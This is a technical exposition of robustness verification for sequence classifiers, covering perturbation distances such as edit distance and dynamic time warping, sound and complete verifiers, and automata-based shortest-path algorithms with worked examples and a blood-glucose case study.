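# Robustness verification of sequence classifiers under perturbation distances

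## Sequence classifiers, distances between sequences, and local robustness

Robustness verification means proving that no small change to an input can change a classifier's output, or finding a counterexample. In the familiar setting, the input is an image with a fixed number of pixels, and a change is small if the pixel values change very little. A sequence classifier instead takes inputs such as a sentence, a month of share prices, a heartbeat or the event log of a running program. The order of the entries matters and the length varies, so a small change may alter a value slightly, replace it, delete it or repeat it. Whether a classifier is robust depends heavily on which of these changes are allowed and how much each adds to the distance between sequences.

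### Classifiers, neighbourhoods and witnesses

A *data sequence* is a non-empty finite sequence v = v₁, …, vₙ whose entries come from an infinite domain, here the rational numbers. A classifier with two labels can be represented by the set L of data sequences it accepts. This also covers classifiers with more labels, because we can check whether v keeps its label y by letting L be the set of all sequences with label y. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines a text classifier as a function from finite sequences of tokens (words or pieces of words) to classes.

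The running example is the classifier "strictly increasing", which accepts a sequence if every entry is larger than the one before it. A sequence with a single entry is therefore always accepted. The input is v = 1, 4, 6. Hong, Jiang and colleagues use this classifier as one of their benchmarks in *Extracting Robust Register Automata from Neural Networks over Data Sequences* (2025). The 2026 revision, *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences*, sets up the robustness question as follows.

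Fix a function D(v,w), the *perturbation cost*, that gives the price of turning v into w. It is never negative, and it is ∞ where no permitted change leads from v to w. For a radius δ > 0, the *neighbourhood* of v contains every sequence that costs strictly less than δ:

Bδ(v) = { w : D(v,w) < δ }

The classifier is *locally robust* at v up to δ if every sequence in Bδ(v) has the same label as v. A *witness* against robustness is a sequence in Bδ(v) with the other label. Hong and colleagues state the definition for an input that L accepts. For a rejected input, the same definition applies with the complement of L in place of L.

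Let d be the infimum of D(v,w) over all w with the other label. Because the neighbourhood contains only sequences at distance strictly less than δ, the classifier is robust at v up to δ exactly when δ ≤ d, whether or not some w with the other label lies at distance exactly d. For example, suppose only the last value of 1, 4, 6 may change. A classifier that tests whether a sequence is strictly increasing first changes its label at 1, 4, 4, which is at distance exactly 2. A classifier that tests whether a sequence never decreases changes its label only once the last value drops below 4, at distances greater than 2 but arbitrarily close to it. Both classifiers are robust up to δ = 2 and no further. If the neighbourhood included its boundary, as it does in the definition Huang and colleagues use, only the second classifier would be robust at radius 2. The difference is harmless for their purpose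 because edits come in whole numbers, so "at most 1" describes the same set as "less than 1.5".

The definition covers every sequence in the neighbourhood, so it does not depend on how an adversary searches for one or what the adversary knows about the classifier. However, it applies to a single input, so a proof of robustness at 1, 4, 6 does not establish robustness at 1, 4, 4.1.

### Five costs

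The simplest costs compare two sequences position by position. All three of the following are ∞ when v and w have different lengths.

- *Hamming*: Ham(v,w) is the number of positions i with vᵢ ≠ wᵢ.
- *Manhattan*: Man(v,w) = Σᵢ |vᵢ − wᵢ|.
- *Last-letter*: Last(v,w) = |vₙ − wₙ| if v and w agree in all earlier positions, and ∞ if they do not.

Hamming cost counts the changed entries, regardless of how much each one changes. It suits words, where the size of a change has no obvious meaning, and *CluCERT* (2025), a method for certifying language models, uses it to count modified tokens. Manhattan cost adds up the sizes of the changes, regardless of how many entries they are spread across. Last-letter cost models a series in which only the newest entry is still uncertain. Hong and colleagues motivate it with price charts that a trading rule classifies as uptrends. On some charts the slightest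 drop in the final price cancels the signal, while on others the price must first fall below an earlier low.

None of the three distances assigns a value to an insertion. A common workaround pads every input to the same maximum length with a dummy token. Appending text then becomes a substitution of trailing dummies, which is how *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) handles adversarial suffixes. This works at the end of the sequence, but an insertion at the front counts as many substitutions because everything after it shifts. With one dummy P, inserting a single value to turn 1, 4, 6, P into 1, 1, 4, 6 changes three positions.

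*Edit distance*, also known as Levenshtein distance, prices that insertion at 1. It is the least number of insertions, deletions and substitutions of single entries that turns v into w. For a formula, let v have n entries and w have m. A *monotone matching* M pairs some positions of v with positions of w without crossings: if i is before i′, then the partner of i is before the partner of i′. Each unmatched entry costs 1, as a deletion or an insertion, and each matched pair costs 1 if its two values differ. Hence

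Edit(v,w) = min over M of [ number of pairs (i,j) in M with vᵢ ≠ wⱼ + (n + m − 2|M|) ]

where |M| is the number of pairs. Hong and colleagues illustrate it with v = 1, 2, 3, 7, 9 and w = 1, 3, 7, 10. Pair the two 1s, the two 3s and the two 7s. The entries 2, 9 and 10 stay unmatched, and the cost is 5 + 4 − 6 = 3. Pair 9 with 10 as well, and the cost falls to 1 for the mismatch plus 5 + 4 − 8 = 1 for the deleted 2, which makes 2. One edit cannot suffice: the lengths differ, so it would have to be a deletion, and deleting an entry of v never produces a 10. So Edit(v,w) = 2.

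*Dynamic time warping* (DTW) comes from speech recognition, where two speakers may pronounce the same word at different speeds. It lets a value in one series match several consecutive values in the other. In *Fortifying Time Series*, Liu, Alpcan and colleagues (2026) argue that position-by-position distances misjudge time series because they don't allow for such differences in timing. In their illustration, a slight shift in time raises the position-by-position distance between two versions of the same signal from 0.2 to 1.4, while the DTW distance stays at 0.2.

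Formally, a *warping path* is a list of index pairs (i,j) that begins at (1,1), ends at (n,m), and at each step advances i by one, or j by one, or both. Every entry of each series thus has at least one partner, and the order never reverses. Then

DTW(v,w) = min over warping paths of Σ |vᵢ − wⱼ|, summed over the pairs (i,j) on the path.

There are far too many paths to try one by one, and no need to. Let T(i,j) be the cheapest cost of aligning the first i entries of v with the first j entries of w. The last step onto (i,j) came from one of three places, so

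T(i,j) = |vᵢ − wⱼ| + min{ T(i−1,j), T(i,j−1), T(i−1,j−1) }

with T(1,1) = |v₁ − w₁| and with cells outside the grid counting as ∞. A table of n × m cells yields the answer. For the pair above, with v down the side and w along the top:

| | 1 | 3 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 17 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 14 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 12 |
| 7 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 9 | 17 | 11 | 3 | 2 |

The bottom right cell gives DTW(v,w) = 2. We can check this directly. The 2 in v must be matched to a value in w, and the nearest are 1 and 3, so this adds at least 1. The 9 must also be matched, and the nearest value is 10, which adds at least another 1. The edit distance for this pair is also 2, but only by coincidence. If we replace the 10 with 100, the edit distance is still 2, while DTW rises to 92.

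Definitions of DTW differ in what they sum. Lemire (2008), in *Faster Retrieval with a Two-Pass Dynamic-Time-Warping Lower Bound*, uses DTWₚ for the version that sums the p-th powers of the differences and then takes the p-th root. The formula above is the case p = 1, while Liu and colleagues use p = 2 by default. A radius under one version does not carry over to another, because the same two sequences can be at different distances. For example, the pair just computed has DTW₁ = 2 and DTW₂ = √2. In nearest-neighbour tests on four synthetic data sets, Lemire found p = 1 a good choice and p = 2 close behind.

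Some of the five costs bound others. Whenever Last(v,w) is finite, it equals Man(v,w), and DTW(v,w) ≤ Man(v,w) because the path that pairs equal positions has cost Man(v,w). A DTW neighbourhood therefore contains the Manhattan neighbourhood of the same radius, which contains the last-letter one, so robustness under DTW implies robustness under the other two at that radius. Edit distance never exceeds Hamming cost, so robustness under edits likewise implies robustness under substitutions. Automata with two reading heads can compute all five costs, which makes a single verification procedure possible.

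### Where DTW stops behaving like a distance

A *metric* is a cost that is symmetric, is zero only between identical objects, and obeys the triangle inequality D(x,z) ≤ D(x,y) + D(y,z). Edit distance is a metric, and Hamming, Manhattan and last-letter cost are also metrics if we allow the value ∞. DTW is symmetric but fails the other two conditions.

Let x = 0, y = 0, 1 and z = 1, 1, 1. The single 0 in x must match both entries of y, so D(x,y) = 0 + 1 = 1. Between y and z, the 0 matches the first 1 and the 1 matches the rest, so D(y,z) = 1. Between x and z, the 0 must match three 1s, so D(x,z) = 3, which is larger than D(x,y) + D(y,z) = 2. If z is lengthened to a thousand 1s, D(x,z) becomes 1000 but the sum is still 2, because the 1 in y can match any number of 1s at distance 0. *The DOPE Distance is SIC* (2022) gives a similar family of examples in which the direct distance is m + n, for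 arbitrarily large m and n, while the distances through an intermediate sequence add up to 2.

Lemire proved that no constant factor independent of the series' length makes the triangle inequality hold for DTW, but that a weaker form does hold. For three series of equal length n, DTWₚ(x,y) + DTWₚ(y,z) is at least DTWₚ(x,z) / min(2c+1, n)^(1/p), where c limits how far apart in time two matched values may be. He then tested 100,000 triples of 100-sample series of each of three types. He found no violations of the triangle inequality in white noise or a standard set of artificial shapes, but among random walks, 20% of the triples violated it for p = 1 and 15% for p = 2. An earlier study that he cites found no violations in about 15 million triples of voice recordings.

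The zero condition fails more systematically. Jain (2018), in *Semi-Metrification of the Dynamic Time Warping Distance*, calls a series without two equal consecutive entries a *condensed form*, and proves that two series have DTW distance 0 exactly when collapsing their consecutive repetitions gives the same condensed form. So (0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) are at distance 0 from each other, but their distances to a third series can differ. In one of Jain's examples, adapted to absolute differences, (0, 1) is at distance 1 from (0, 2), while (0, 1, 1) is at distance 2 because each 1 adds 1 to the total. The neighbourhood of radius 1.5 around (0, 1) therefore contains (0, 2), but the one around (0, 1, 1) does not.

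None of this affects verification at a single input, because local robustness depends only on which sequences lie below δ and never requires adding two costs. Huang and colleagues make a similar remark about edit distance with a restricted set of edits. If deletions are allowed and insertions are not, the cost is not even symmetric, but their results still hold. However, a verdict at one input no longer carries over to others as it would under a metric, where robustness at x up to δ guarantees robustness up to δ − r at every y at distance r. For example, a classifier that rejects only z = 1, 1, 1 is robust under DTW at x = 0 up to δ = 3. The sequence y = 0, 1 lies at cost 1 from x, so if DTW were a metric, the classifier would be robust at y up to 2. But z lies at cost 1 from y and has a different label.

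### The nearest flip for 1, 4, 6

"Strictly increasing" is simple enough to find the cheapest flip under every cost with pencil and paper.

Under Hamming cost, one substitution is enough, as in 1, 4, 4, and every sequence other than v has cost at least 1. The minimum under edit distance is also 1. With edit distance, an insertion can also break the order, as in 1, 4, 6, 6, but a deletion cannot, because an increasing sequence stays increasing when it loses an entry. Under last-letter cost, the final 6 has to be lowered to 4, which has cost 2.

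Manhattan distance allows changes to several entries at once, such as raising the 4 and lowering the 6, but this does not reduce the minimum distance. A sequence w of length three that is not strictly increasing has some neighbouring pair with wᵢ ≥ wᵢ₊₁. The sizes of the changes at these two positions must add up to at least the gap vᵢ₊₁ − vᵢ. The gaps in 1, 4, 6 are 3 and 2, so the minimum distance is 2, which the sequences 1, 4, 4 and 1, 5, 5 and 1, 6, 6 all attain.

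DTW gives 0 because repeating the first value of 1, 4, 6 produces 1, 1, 4, 6, which has the same condensed form but is not strictly increasing.

| Cost | A cheapest flip | Its cost | Any strictly increasing v with two or more entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamming | 1, 4, 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Edit | 1, 4, 6, 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Last-letter | 1, 4, 4 | 2 | the last gap, vₙ − vₙ₋₁ |
| Manhattan | 1, 5, 5 | 2 | the smallest gap |
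| DTW | 1, 1, 4, 6 | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows that 1, 4, 6 is no safer than 1, 1.001, 1.002 under Hamming and edit cost, because a single replaced value can be anything. Manhattan cost does distinguish the two. In their experiments, Hong and colleagues set δ = 1 for last-letter, Manhattan and DTW cost, and δ = 1.5 for Hamming and edit distance, which allows only one change. At these radii, the same classifier at the same input is robust under two of the costs and not robust under the other three.

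Under DTW, no positive radius is safe even if the classifier checks for "never decreasing" instead of "strictly increasing". The relaxed classifier accepts 1, 1, 4, 6, and no flip is at distance 0 any more. But it rejects 1, 4, 6, 5.99, which is at DTW distance 0.01 from 1, 4, 6, and moving the last value closer to 6 makes that distance as small as one likes.

A flip at distance 0 is possible only because w can differ in length from v. Suppose w must have three entries, like v. If the 4 and the 6 of v are matched to the same entry of w, that entry adds at least 2 to the distance, and if the 1 and the 4 are, it adds at least 3. If no entries share a match, the path follows the diagonal and the distance is the Manhattan distance, which is also at least 2 for a flip. The smallest distance that allows a flip therefore rises from 0 to 2. The anomaly detectors in Liu and colleagues read windows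 of a fixed length, and a certificate for such a window does not cover a change of length like the one from v to 1, 1, 4, 6.

### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier takes a classifier, an input, a distance function and a radius, and automates the robustness check done by hand in the last few paragraphs. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) models it as a function that returns 1 for a proof of robustness, −1 for a counterexample and 0 for an inconclusive run.

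A verifier is *sound* if it never certifies a non-robust input as robust. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "inconclusive" is sound. A verifier is *complete* if it always returns a verdict and certifies every robust input. A verifier that is both sound and complete correctly decides whether any given input is robust.

For neural networks, the worst-case running time of complete verification grows exponentially with the size of the network, as *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) notes. Many tools therefore solve a relaxation, an easier problem whose solution never certifies a non-robust input but misses some robust ones. If such a tool certifies 70 inputs out of 100, those 70 are robust, and the other 30 may or may not be. In practice, the same program can be complete on some problems and incomplete on others. The network verifier Marabou may run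 out of time on a hard instance, but *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) reports that Marabou's answer is always conclusive for networks with a single layer of ten neurons.

A soundness claim must also specify which classifier it covers. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish the network as a mathematical function, computed with unlimited precision, from the network that runs on a chip and rounds at every step. A proof about the function does not automatically hold for the program. To show this, they built networks that detect the order and precision of the arithmetic operations around them and behave accordingly. These networks misled every verifier they tried. Rounding cannot affect a classifier that only compares rational numbers with one another, such as "strictly increasing", as long as the program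 stores the numbers exactly.

The other main distinction is how much access the verifier has to the classifier. With *white-box* access, it can inspect the classifier's internals, such as the weights of a network or the states and transitions of an automaton. With *black-box* access, it can only submit sequences and observe the labels they receive.

With black-box access, a verifier can confirm a witness with one query, but it cannot prove robustness when the neighbourhood is infinite, as it nearly always is over the rational numbers. Suppose a verifier queries a million sequences from the neighbourhood of v and all of them keep the label. Some other classifier returns the same labels on those sequences but a different label on another sequence in the neighbourhood. The verifier cannot distinguish the two classifiers, so if it certifies the first as robust, it also wrongly certifies the second.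 Beyond confirming witnesses, black-box methods can only support weaker claims, such as one that holds with high probability for inputs from some distribution, or one about an automaton that approximates the network.

### When a flip is an error

Every sequence in the last table flips the label of "strictly increasing", and every flip is correct. For example, 1, 4, 4 is not strictly increasing, so a classifier that still accepted it would be wrong. Local robustness compares the classifier's labels for v and w without checking whether either label is correct.

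Two ways to bring it in compete in learning theory. Write h for the classifier, c for the true labelling, and draw an input x at random. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) distinguishes

- the *constant-in-the-ball* risk, the probability that some z within distance ρ of x has h(z) ≠ c(x), and
- the *exact-in-the-ball* risk, the probability that some z within distance ρ of x has h(z) ≠ c(z).

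The constant-in-the-ball risk needs only the true label of x, which any labelled data set supplies, and most of the literature uses it. However, even a perfect classifier, with h = c everywhere, can have positive risk under this definition, because the true label can change inside the ball. The example at 1, 4, 6 is such a case for any Manhattan radius above 2. The exact-in-the-ball risk is zero for a perfect classifier, but evaluating it requires the true label of every neighbour, which is unavailable for most real tasks. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) compares the two risks as the ball grows to cover the whole input space. The classifier that minimises the constant-in-the-ball risk becomes a constant function, while the minimiser of the exact-in-the-ball risk is still c.

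A verifier of local robustness will certify that constant function at every input and every radius. The verdict becomes a statement about correctness if we also assume that the classifier labels v correctly and that the true label does not change within the neighbourhood. Under these assumptions the rival definitions of an adversarial example coincide, as *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) points out for images that look alike to a human observer. A witness is then an error, and a certificate means that the classifier is right throughout the neighbourhood.

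The second assumption is usually fair for images and tiny radii, but it is less reliable for sequences. Changing one character can turn a word into a different word, and *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) notes that a text-to-image system then draws a different object, as it should. The choice of cost function is therefore a claim about the task. Choosing DTW implies that repeating a value does not change the true label. That is reasonable if a sensor sometimes records the same reading twice and the label means "the temperature is rising", so a flip at 1, 1, 4, 6 is a bug. If the label means "strictly increasing", repeating a value can change the true label, and the flip is not a bug.

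### Distances between sentences and distances between embeddings

Much verification of language models measures distance between the vectors that represent words, rather than between the word sequences themselves. A network for text first replaces each word with such a vector, called its *embedding*, and does all later computation on these vectors. Vectors have ordinary geometric distances, so a verifier built for images can prove that the label is constant on a small ball around the embedded sentence.

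Nearly all the points in such a ball correspond to no sentence, because the vocabulary is finite and the vector space is not. A harmless synonym may lie outside the ball. If the writer drops a word, the new sentence has one vector fewer, so it is not a point in the same space. *NLP Verification* (2024) uses the term *embedding gap* for the mismatch between geometric regions and the changes to sentences that people care about. Its remedy is to generate variants of a sentence, embed them, enclose the resulting points in a geometric shape, and verify the classifier over that shape. The gap is hard to close this way for insertions and deletions. Huang and colleagues observe that certificates in embedding space typically fail to cover even a single edit.

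Hamming and edit distance apply to the sentence before it is embedded, so every element of their neighbourhoods is a sequence someone could type. For the same reason, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of methods that limit how fast a network's output can change, uses Levenshtein distance for language models. But these distances ignore meaning. Replacing "good" with either "fine" or "bad" gives a distance of 1, though only the change to "bad" should alter the classification of a film review. Sequences of numbers avoid the embedding problem because their entries are the input, so a neighbour under Manhattan distance or DTW is another series of measurements.

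## Robustness over a finite alphabet as a shortest-path problem

A *word* is a finite sequence of letters from a finite alphabet Σ, such as the amino acids in a protein or the event types in a log, and a *language* is a set of words. Many classifiers of words are finite automata, either by design or because an algorithm extracted them from a neural network. A finite automaton can also track the edit distance from a fixed input. Combining the two automata gives a finite graph in which a shortest path gives the smallest edit to the input that changes its label. Hong and colleagues use the same idea for infinite alphabets, after proving that searching finitely many values is enough.

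### Automata with and without costs

A *deterministic finite automaton* (DFA) has finitely many states, one of them the start state and some of them accepting. Each state has exactly one transition for each letter. The automaton reads a word letter by letter and accepts it if the last state is accepting. *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues, 2024) uses *recognizer* for any device that accepts or rejects strings, whether it is an automaton or a neural network. A language is *regular* if some DFA recognises it.

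The example in this section is the classifier "contains at least one a" over the alphabet {a, b}. Its DFA has two states. It starts in N, for "no a so far", and moves to the accepting state Y when it reads an a. It never leaves Y. Swapping accepting and non-accepting states gives a DFA for the words with the other label: b, bb, bbb and so on. (The swapped automaton also accepts the empty word, which makes no difference below.)

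The swap works only for deterministic automata. A *nondeterministic* automaton may have several transitions for the same letter, and it accepts a word if at least one run ends in an accepting state. To complement it, we generally have to convert it to a DFA first, which can raise the number of states from n to 2ⁿ.

In a *weighted automaton*, every transition also has a non-negative cost. A path costs the sum of its transitions, and a word costs as much as its cheapest accepting path, or ∞ if it has none. So the automaton combines costs with two operations, + along a path and min between paths. Together they form the *tropical semiring*, in which min plays the part of ordinary addition and + the part of multiplication. The distributive law still holds:

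c + min(x, y) = min(c + x, c + y)

This law makes the computation efficient. If two paths meet at a state and continue in the same way, the one with the greater distance at that state can never end with the smaller distance, so an algorithm can store one number per state instead of one per path.

### The distance from a word to the other label

Let K be the language of all words whose label differs from that of v. The distance from v to K is

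D(v, K) = min over w in K of D(v, w)

This is the threshold d from the previous section, the largest δ up to which the classifier is robust at v. Any algorithm that computes the distance from a word to a regular language therefore also computes the exact robustness radius.

Allauzen and Mohri (2009), in *Linear-Space Computation of the Edit-Distance between a String and a Finite Automaton*, compute this distance using three machines. The automaton X is a chain with states 0, 1, …, n that accepts only v. The automaton A accepts K. The third machine, T, connects X to A. It is a *transducer*, an automaton whose transitions write output as well as read input. T has a single state, and its transitions are the edit operations, which copy a letter with weight 0 or replace, delete or insert a letter with weight 1. Every path through T that reads v and writes w is one way of editing v into w, so the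 smallest total weight of any such path is Edit(v,w).

The algorithm runs the three machines together.

1. Create a vertex (i, q) for every position i from 0 to n and every state q of A. It stands for the situation in which the edit has used up the first i letters of v, and A has reached q on the letters written so far.
2. From (i, q), add an edge for each letter y that can take the place of vᵢ₊₁. It leads to (i+1, q′), where q′ is the state that A reaches from q by reading y. It costs 0 if y = vᵢ₊₁ and 1 otherwise.
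3. Add an edge of cost 1 to (i+1, q) for deleting vᵢ₊₁, and an edge of cost 1 to (i, q′) for inserting each letter y.
4. Find the cheapest path from position 0 and the start state of A to position n and any accepting state of A.

The letters along each path to a target spell a word w in K, and the path's weight is the total weight of one way of editing v into w. Conversely, every way of editing v into a word of K corresponds to such a path. A shortest path therefore has weight D(v, K), and its letters spell a nearest flip. Since no edge has a negative weight, Dijkstra's algorithm finds such a path.

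The search covers words of every length, although the graph is finite. If a path returns to a vertex, removing the loop does not increase the path's total weight, so some shortest path visits no vertex twice. The word spelled along that path has fewer letters than the graph has vertices.

### "At least one a" at aba

For v = aba there are four positions and two states, so the graph has 8 vertices. The search starts at (0, N). The target is (3, N), because N is the accepting state of the swapped automaton. These are the shortest distances from the start:

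| | before aba | after a | after ab | after aba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N, no a written | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Y, an a written | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Staying in N past the first a requires replacing or deleting it, which adds 1 to the distance. Copying the b adds nothing, and replacing or deleting the second a adds another 1, so the distance to the target is 2. The path along the bottom row, which copies aba unchanged, has length 0 but never reaches the target because no edge leads from Y back to N. Replacing both a's with b gives bbb, and deleting both gives b.

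The classifier is thus robust at aba for every δ ≤ 2, and bbb is a witness for any larger radius. Random testing gives a weaker guarantee. Butoi and colleagues create difficult negative examples for training by applying a few random edits to a string in the language, and they then have to check each result because the edited string may still belong to the language. For example, every string one edit away from aba is still in the language.

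### Time and memory since 1974

The algorithms are older than the robustness question. Biologists wanted the distance from a protein sequence to a family of related proteins, and speech researchers wanted the error rate of a recogniser that outputs a graph of candidate transcriptions. Both problems require computing the distance to a language. Robustness verification uses the same computation to find the distance to the language's complement.

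Wagner published the first algorithm for the distance between a word and a finite automaton in 1974. Sankoff and Kruskal, and later Myers and Miller, improved its bounds for automata of special shapes. Allauzen and Mohri showed that these methods are the same shortest-path algorithm, differing only in the order they process vertices. In the table, n is the length of v, s is the size of the alphabet, q is the number of states in A, and m is the total number of states and transitions in A.

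| Algorithm | Automata | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wagner | all | O(nq²) | O(q²s + nq) |
| Sankoff and Kruskal | without cycles | O(nm) | O(nm) |
| Myers and Miller | without cycles, or built from a regular expression by Thompson's method | O(nm) | O(n + m) |
| Allauzen and Mohri | all | O(nm log q) | O(n + m) |

A DFA has at most s transitions per state, so for a fixed alphabet m grows only in proportion to q. The time then falls from about nq² to about nq log q.

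Every edge in the graph stays at its position or advances by one, so the distances at position i depend only on those at positions i−1 and i. An algorithm that finishes one position before starting the next can therefore save memory by storing only the distances for those two positions. For a word of 1,000 letters and an automaton with 100 states, it stores 200 distances at a time instead of about 100,000.

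But it also discards the path, and with it the witness. Allauzen and Mohri recover the path with a technique due to Hirschberg. They compute the distance from the start to each vertex at the middle position and from each of these vertices to the target. The vertex with the smallest sum of the two distances lies on a shortest path. For aba the middle position is 1, where N has the sum 1 + 1 = 2 and Y has 0 + ∞, so the path goes through (1, N). The algorithm then splits the problem at that vertex and repeats the procedure on each half. Memory stays linear, and the time grows by a factor of log n.

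### Neighbourhoods defined by a transducer

Edit distance gives every mistake the same weight, wherever it occurs, but real errors are less uniform. A sensor may drop out for several readings in a row, and a machine operator may pick the gear next to the right one but hardly ever one far away. In *Weighted Transducers for Robustness Verification*, Filiot, Mazzocchi and colleagues (2020) therefore let the user replace the edit transducer T with any weighted transducer that can rewrite each of its inputs into itself at cost 0. The neighbourhood of u contains every word w that the transducer can produce from u at cost at most ν, so it includes its boundary, unlike the neighbourhoods defined earlier.

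Filiot and colleagues combine the weights τ₁, …, τₙ along a run by taking their sum, their mean, or a discounted sum Σ λⁱ⁻¹τᵢ with λ between 0 and 1, in which early errors count more. A run with weights 0, 1, 1, 0 has sum 2, mean 1/2 and, for λ = 1/2, discounted sum 3/4.

One of their case studies concerns a motor with five gears. After a fault, the operator must select gear 3, 4 or 5 at once, avoid gears 1 and 2 for the next five cycles, and then stay in gear 4 or 5 until the fault ends. The command sequences 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4 both satisfy this rule. In the perturbation model, any command may slip by one gear, at cost 1. No combination of slips makes 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 break the rule, so its robustness is ∞. A single slip makes 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4 break it, at a mean cost of 1/6. If the transducer allows slips only in bursts, the mean cost rises to 1/2. A yes-or-no check would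 not have separated the two sequences, and both would have appeared fragile under edit distance, which allows a jump from gear 4 to gear 1.

One objection is that someone has to write the transducer. Fisman and Sudit (2025), in *ω-Regular Robustness*, point out that weighted transducers leave the model of deviations to an outside source. They instead derive a ranking of infinite words from the property itself. For the property "every request eventually receives a grant", their ranking places a system that answers after two ticks above one that answers after ninety. This requires no error model, but ranking words by how well they satisfy a property does not determine which errors are likely, so it doesn't replace a neighbourhood.

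### Many inputs at once

With a single input v, the transducer version of the problem is *robust membership*, which means deciding whether every rewriting of v at cost at most ν stays in L. Filiot and colleagues also consider a regular language N of inputs, for which *robust inclusion* holds if every rewriting of every word in N at cost at most ν stays in L. *Threshold synthesis* is the problem of finding the values of ν for which robust inclusion holds.

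Both problems are solvable in polynomial time for all three ways of combining weights, provided L is given as a DFA; N may be given as a nondeterministic automaton. The graph is nearly the same as before, with the transducer, restricted to inputs from N, replacing the chain for v. The DFA for L reads the transducer's output. The targets are the vertices where the transducer accepts and the DFA rejects. For sums, Dijkstra's algorithm computes a path of minimum total weight.

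Mean costs need more care because repeating a loop can lower the mean. Take a transducer that copies each letter or changes an a to a b at weight 1, and let N and L both be "contains at least one a". To take a word out of L, the transducer must change every a, so the mean cost is the proportion of a's in the word. This is 1/2 for ab and 1/3 for abb, and it approaches 0 as more b's are added but never reaches it. Hence ν = 0 is safe and every positive ν is unsafe. The algorithm of Filiot and colleagues handles such cases by comparing the lowest-cost loop with the lowest-cost path that has no loops.

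*Edit Distance for Pushdown Automata* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2015) considers a problem that sounds similar but is much harder, which is to decide whether every word of one regular language lies within k edits of some word of another. This is PSpace-complete even for two DFAs, meaning that it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. All known algorithms for such problems take exponential time in the worst case. Robust inclusion fails if some word u in N can be rewritten, within the allowed distance, into a word w outside L, and one path in the graph is enough to show this. In the harder problem, a counterexample is a word u that is too far from *every* word of the other language, which no single path can show.

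The same difficulty appears when we ask which inputs are robust. Filiot and colleagues call the set of all ν-robust words the *robust kernel*. It shrinks as ν grows. The paper states this inclusion backwards, but its proof supports the correct direction. For sums, we can compute the kernel using columns like those in the table for aba. Each column lists the lowest cost of reaching each state and depends only on the previous column and the next letter. If we treat all costs above ν as one value, there are at most (ν+2)ᵖ different columns, where p is the number of transducer states times the number of DFA states. These columns become the states of a new DFA that accepts exactly the robust words. For "contains at least one a" under edit distance, it accepts the words with more than ν a's.

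This DFA can be exponentially large, and deciding whether it accepts any word is PSpace-complete. To prove hardness, Filiot and colleagues reduce from the PSpace-complete problem of deciding whether n given DFAs all accept some common word. They build a transducer that can rewrite a word w into a forbidden word for each of the n automata, at cost 1 if that automaton accepts w and 0 if it rejects w. With ν = 0, a word is robust exactly when all n automata accept it.

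For means, the kernel need not be regular. With the transducer that turns a into b and ν = 1/2, a word is a robust member of "contains at least one a" exactly when it has more a's than b's. No finite automaton can recognise this language, because the surplus of a's over b's can grow without limit. Filiot and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide in general whether the kernel for means is empty. They leave the question open for discounted sums, except when the cost of every run differs from ν by at least some fixed positive amount. The kernel is then regular, and an algorithm can construct it.

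### Blood glucose traces that almost match a pattern

Filiot and colleagues tested threshold synthesis on continuous glucose monitor readings from nearly 50 people with type 1 diabetes. The data covered 2,032 nights, with a reading every five minutes. The researchers divided the range of readings into intervals, which gave an alphabet of 20 letters, and turned each night into a word of about 140 letters.

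They then searched for three dangerous patterns: glucose below 70 mg/dl for more than three hours, glucose above 300 mg/dl for more than three hours, and a rise from below 70 to at least 300 mg/dl within two hours. An exact search misses cases that a doctor would take seriously, such as 71 mg/dl for two and three quarter hours. So the researchers modelled the monitor's errors with a transducer, whose states track sensor dropouts and whether the patient had calibrated the device. Changing a reading has twice the weight after a calibration. For each night, they computed the smallest mean weight at which the transducer turns the trace into the pattern. In the terms used above, every night has the label "no match", and this weight is the distance to the nearest flip.

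| Pattern | Cost 0 | Up to 0.1 | 0.1 to 1 | Above 1 | No rewriting possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long low | 0 | 8 | 2 | 95 | 1,927 |
| Long high | 0 | 28 | 13 | 0 | 1,991 |
| Rebound | 0 | 11 | 10 | 0 | 2,011 |

The robust search found a few dozen near misses, including a rebound at cost 0.02 that peaked just below 300 mg/dl. An exact search would have found nothing. The slowest of the three searches took a little over four hours, or about seven seconds per night. The ranking's usefulness depends on the costs, which the researchers chose by hand. They leave a detailed model of the monitor's errors to later work.

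### Functions that output strings

Robustness has another meaning for a transducer that computes a function, such as a spelling corrector or the part of a compiler that turns program text into tokens. Such a function should give different outputs for different inputs, so it makes no sense to require a constant output on a neighbourhood. Instead, a small change in the input should cause a proportionally small change in the output. Henzinger, Otop and Samanta (2014), in *Lipschitz Robustness of Finite-state Transducers*, call a transducer F *K-robust* if

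d(F(s), F(t)) ≤ K · d(s, t)

for all inputs s and t at finite distance. The name comes from Lipschitz continuity, the same condition for functions on numbers. One of their examples maps aaa…a to itself but maps baa…a to bbb…b. The two inputs differ in one position and the outputs in all positions, so the transducer is not K-robust for any K.

This condition barely distinguishes between classifiers. Suppose different labels are at distance 1 and we measure the distance between inputs in edits. If K ≥ 1, every classifier satisfies the condition, because two different words are at least one edit apart. If K < 1, only a constant classifier does, because a chain of single edits connects any accepted word to any rejected one, and one of those edits must change the label. Local robustness is informative for classifiers because it concerns one input at a time.

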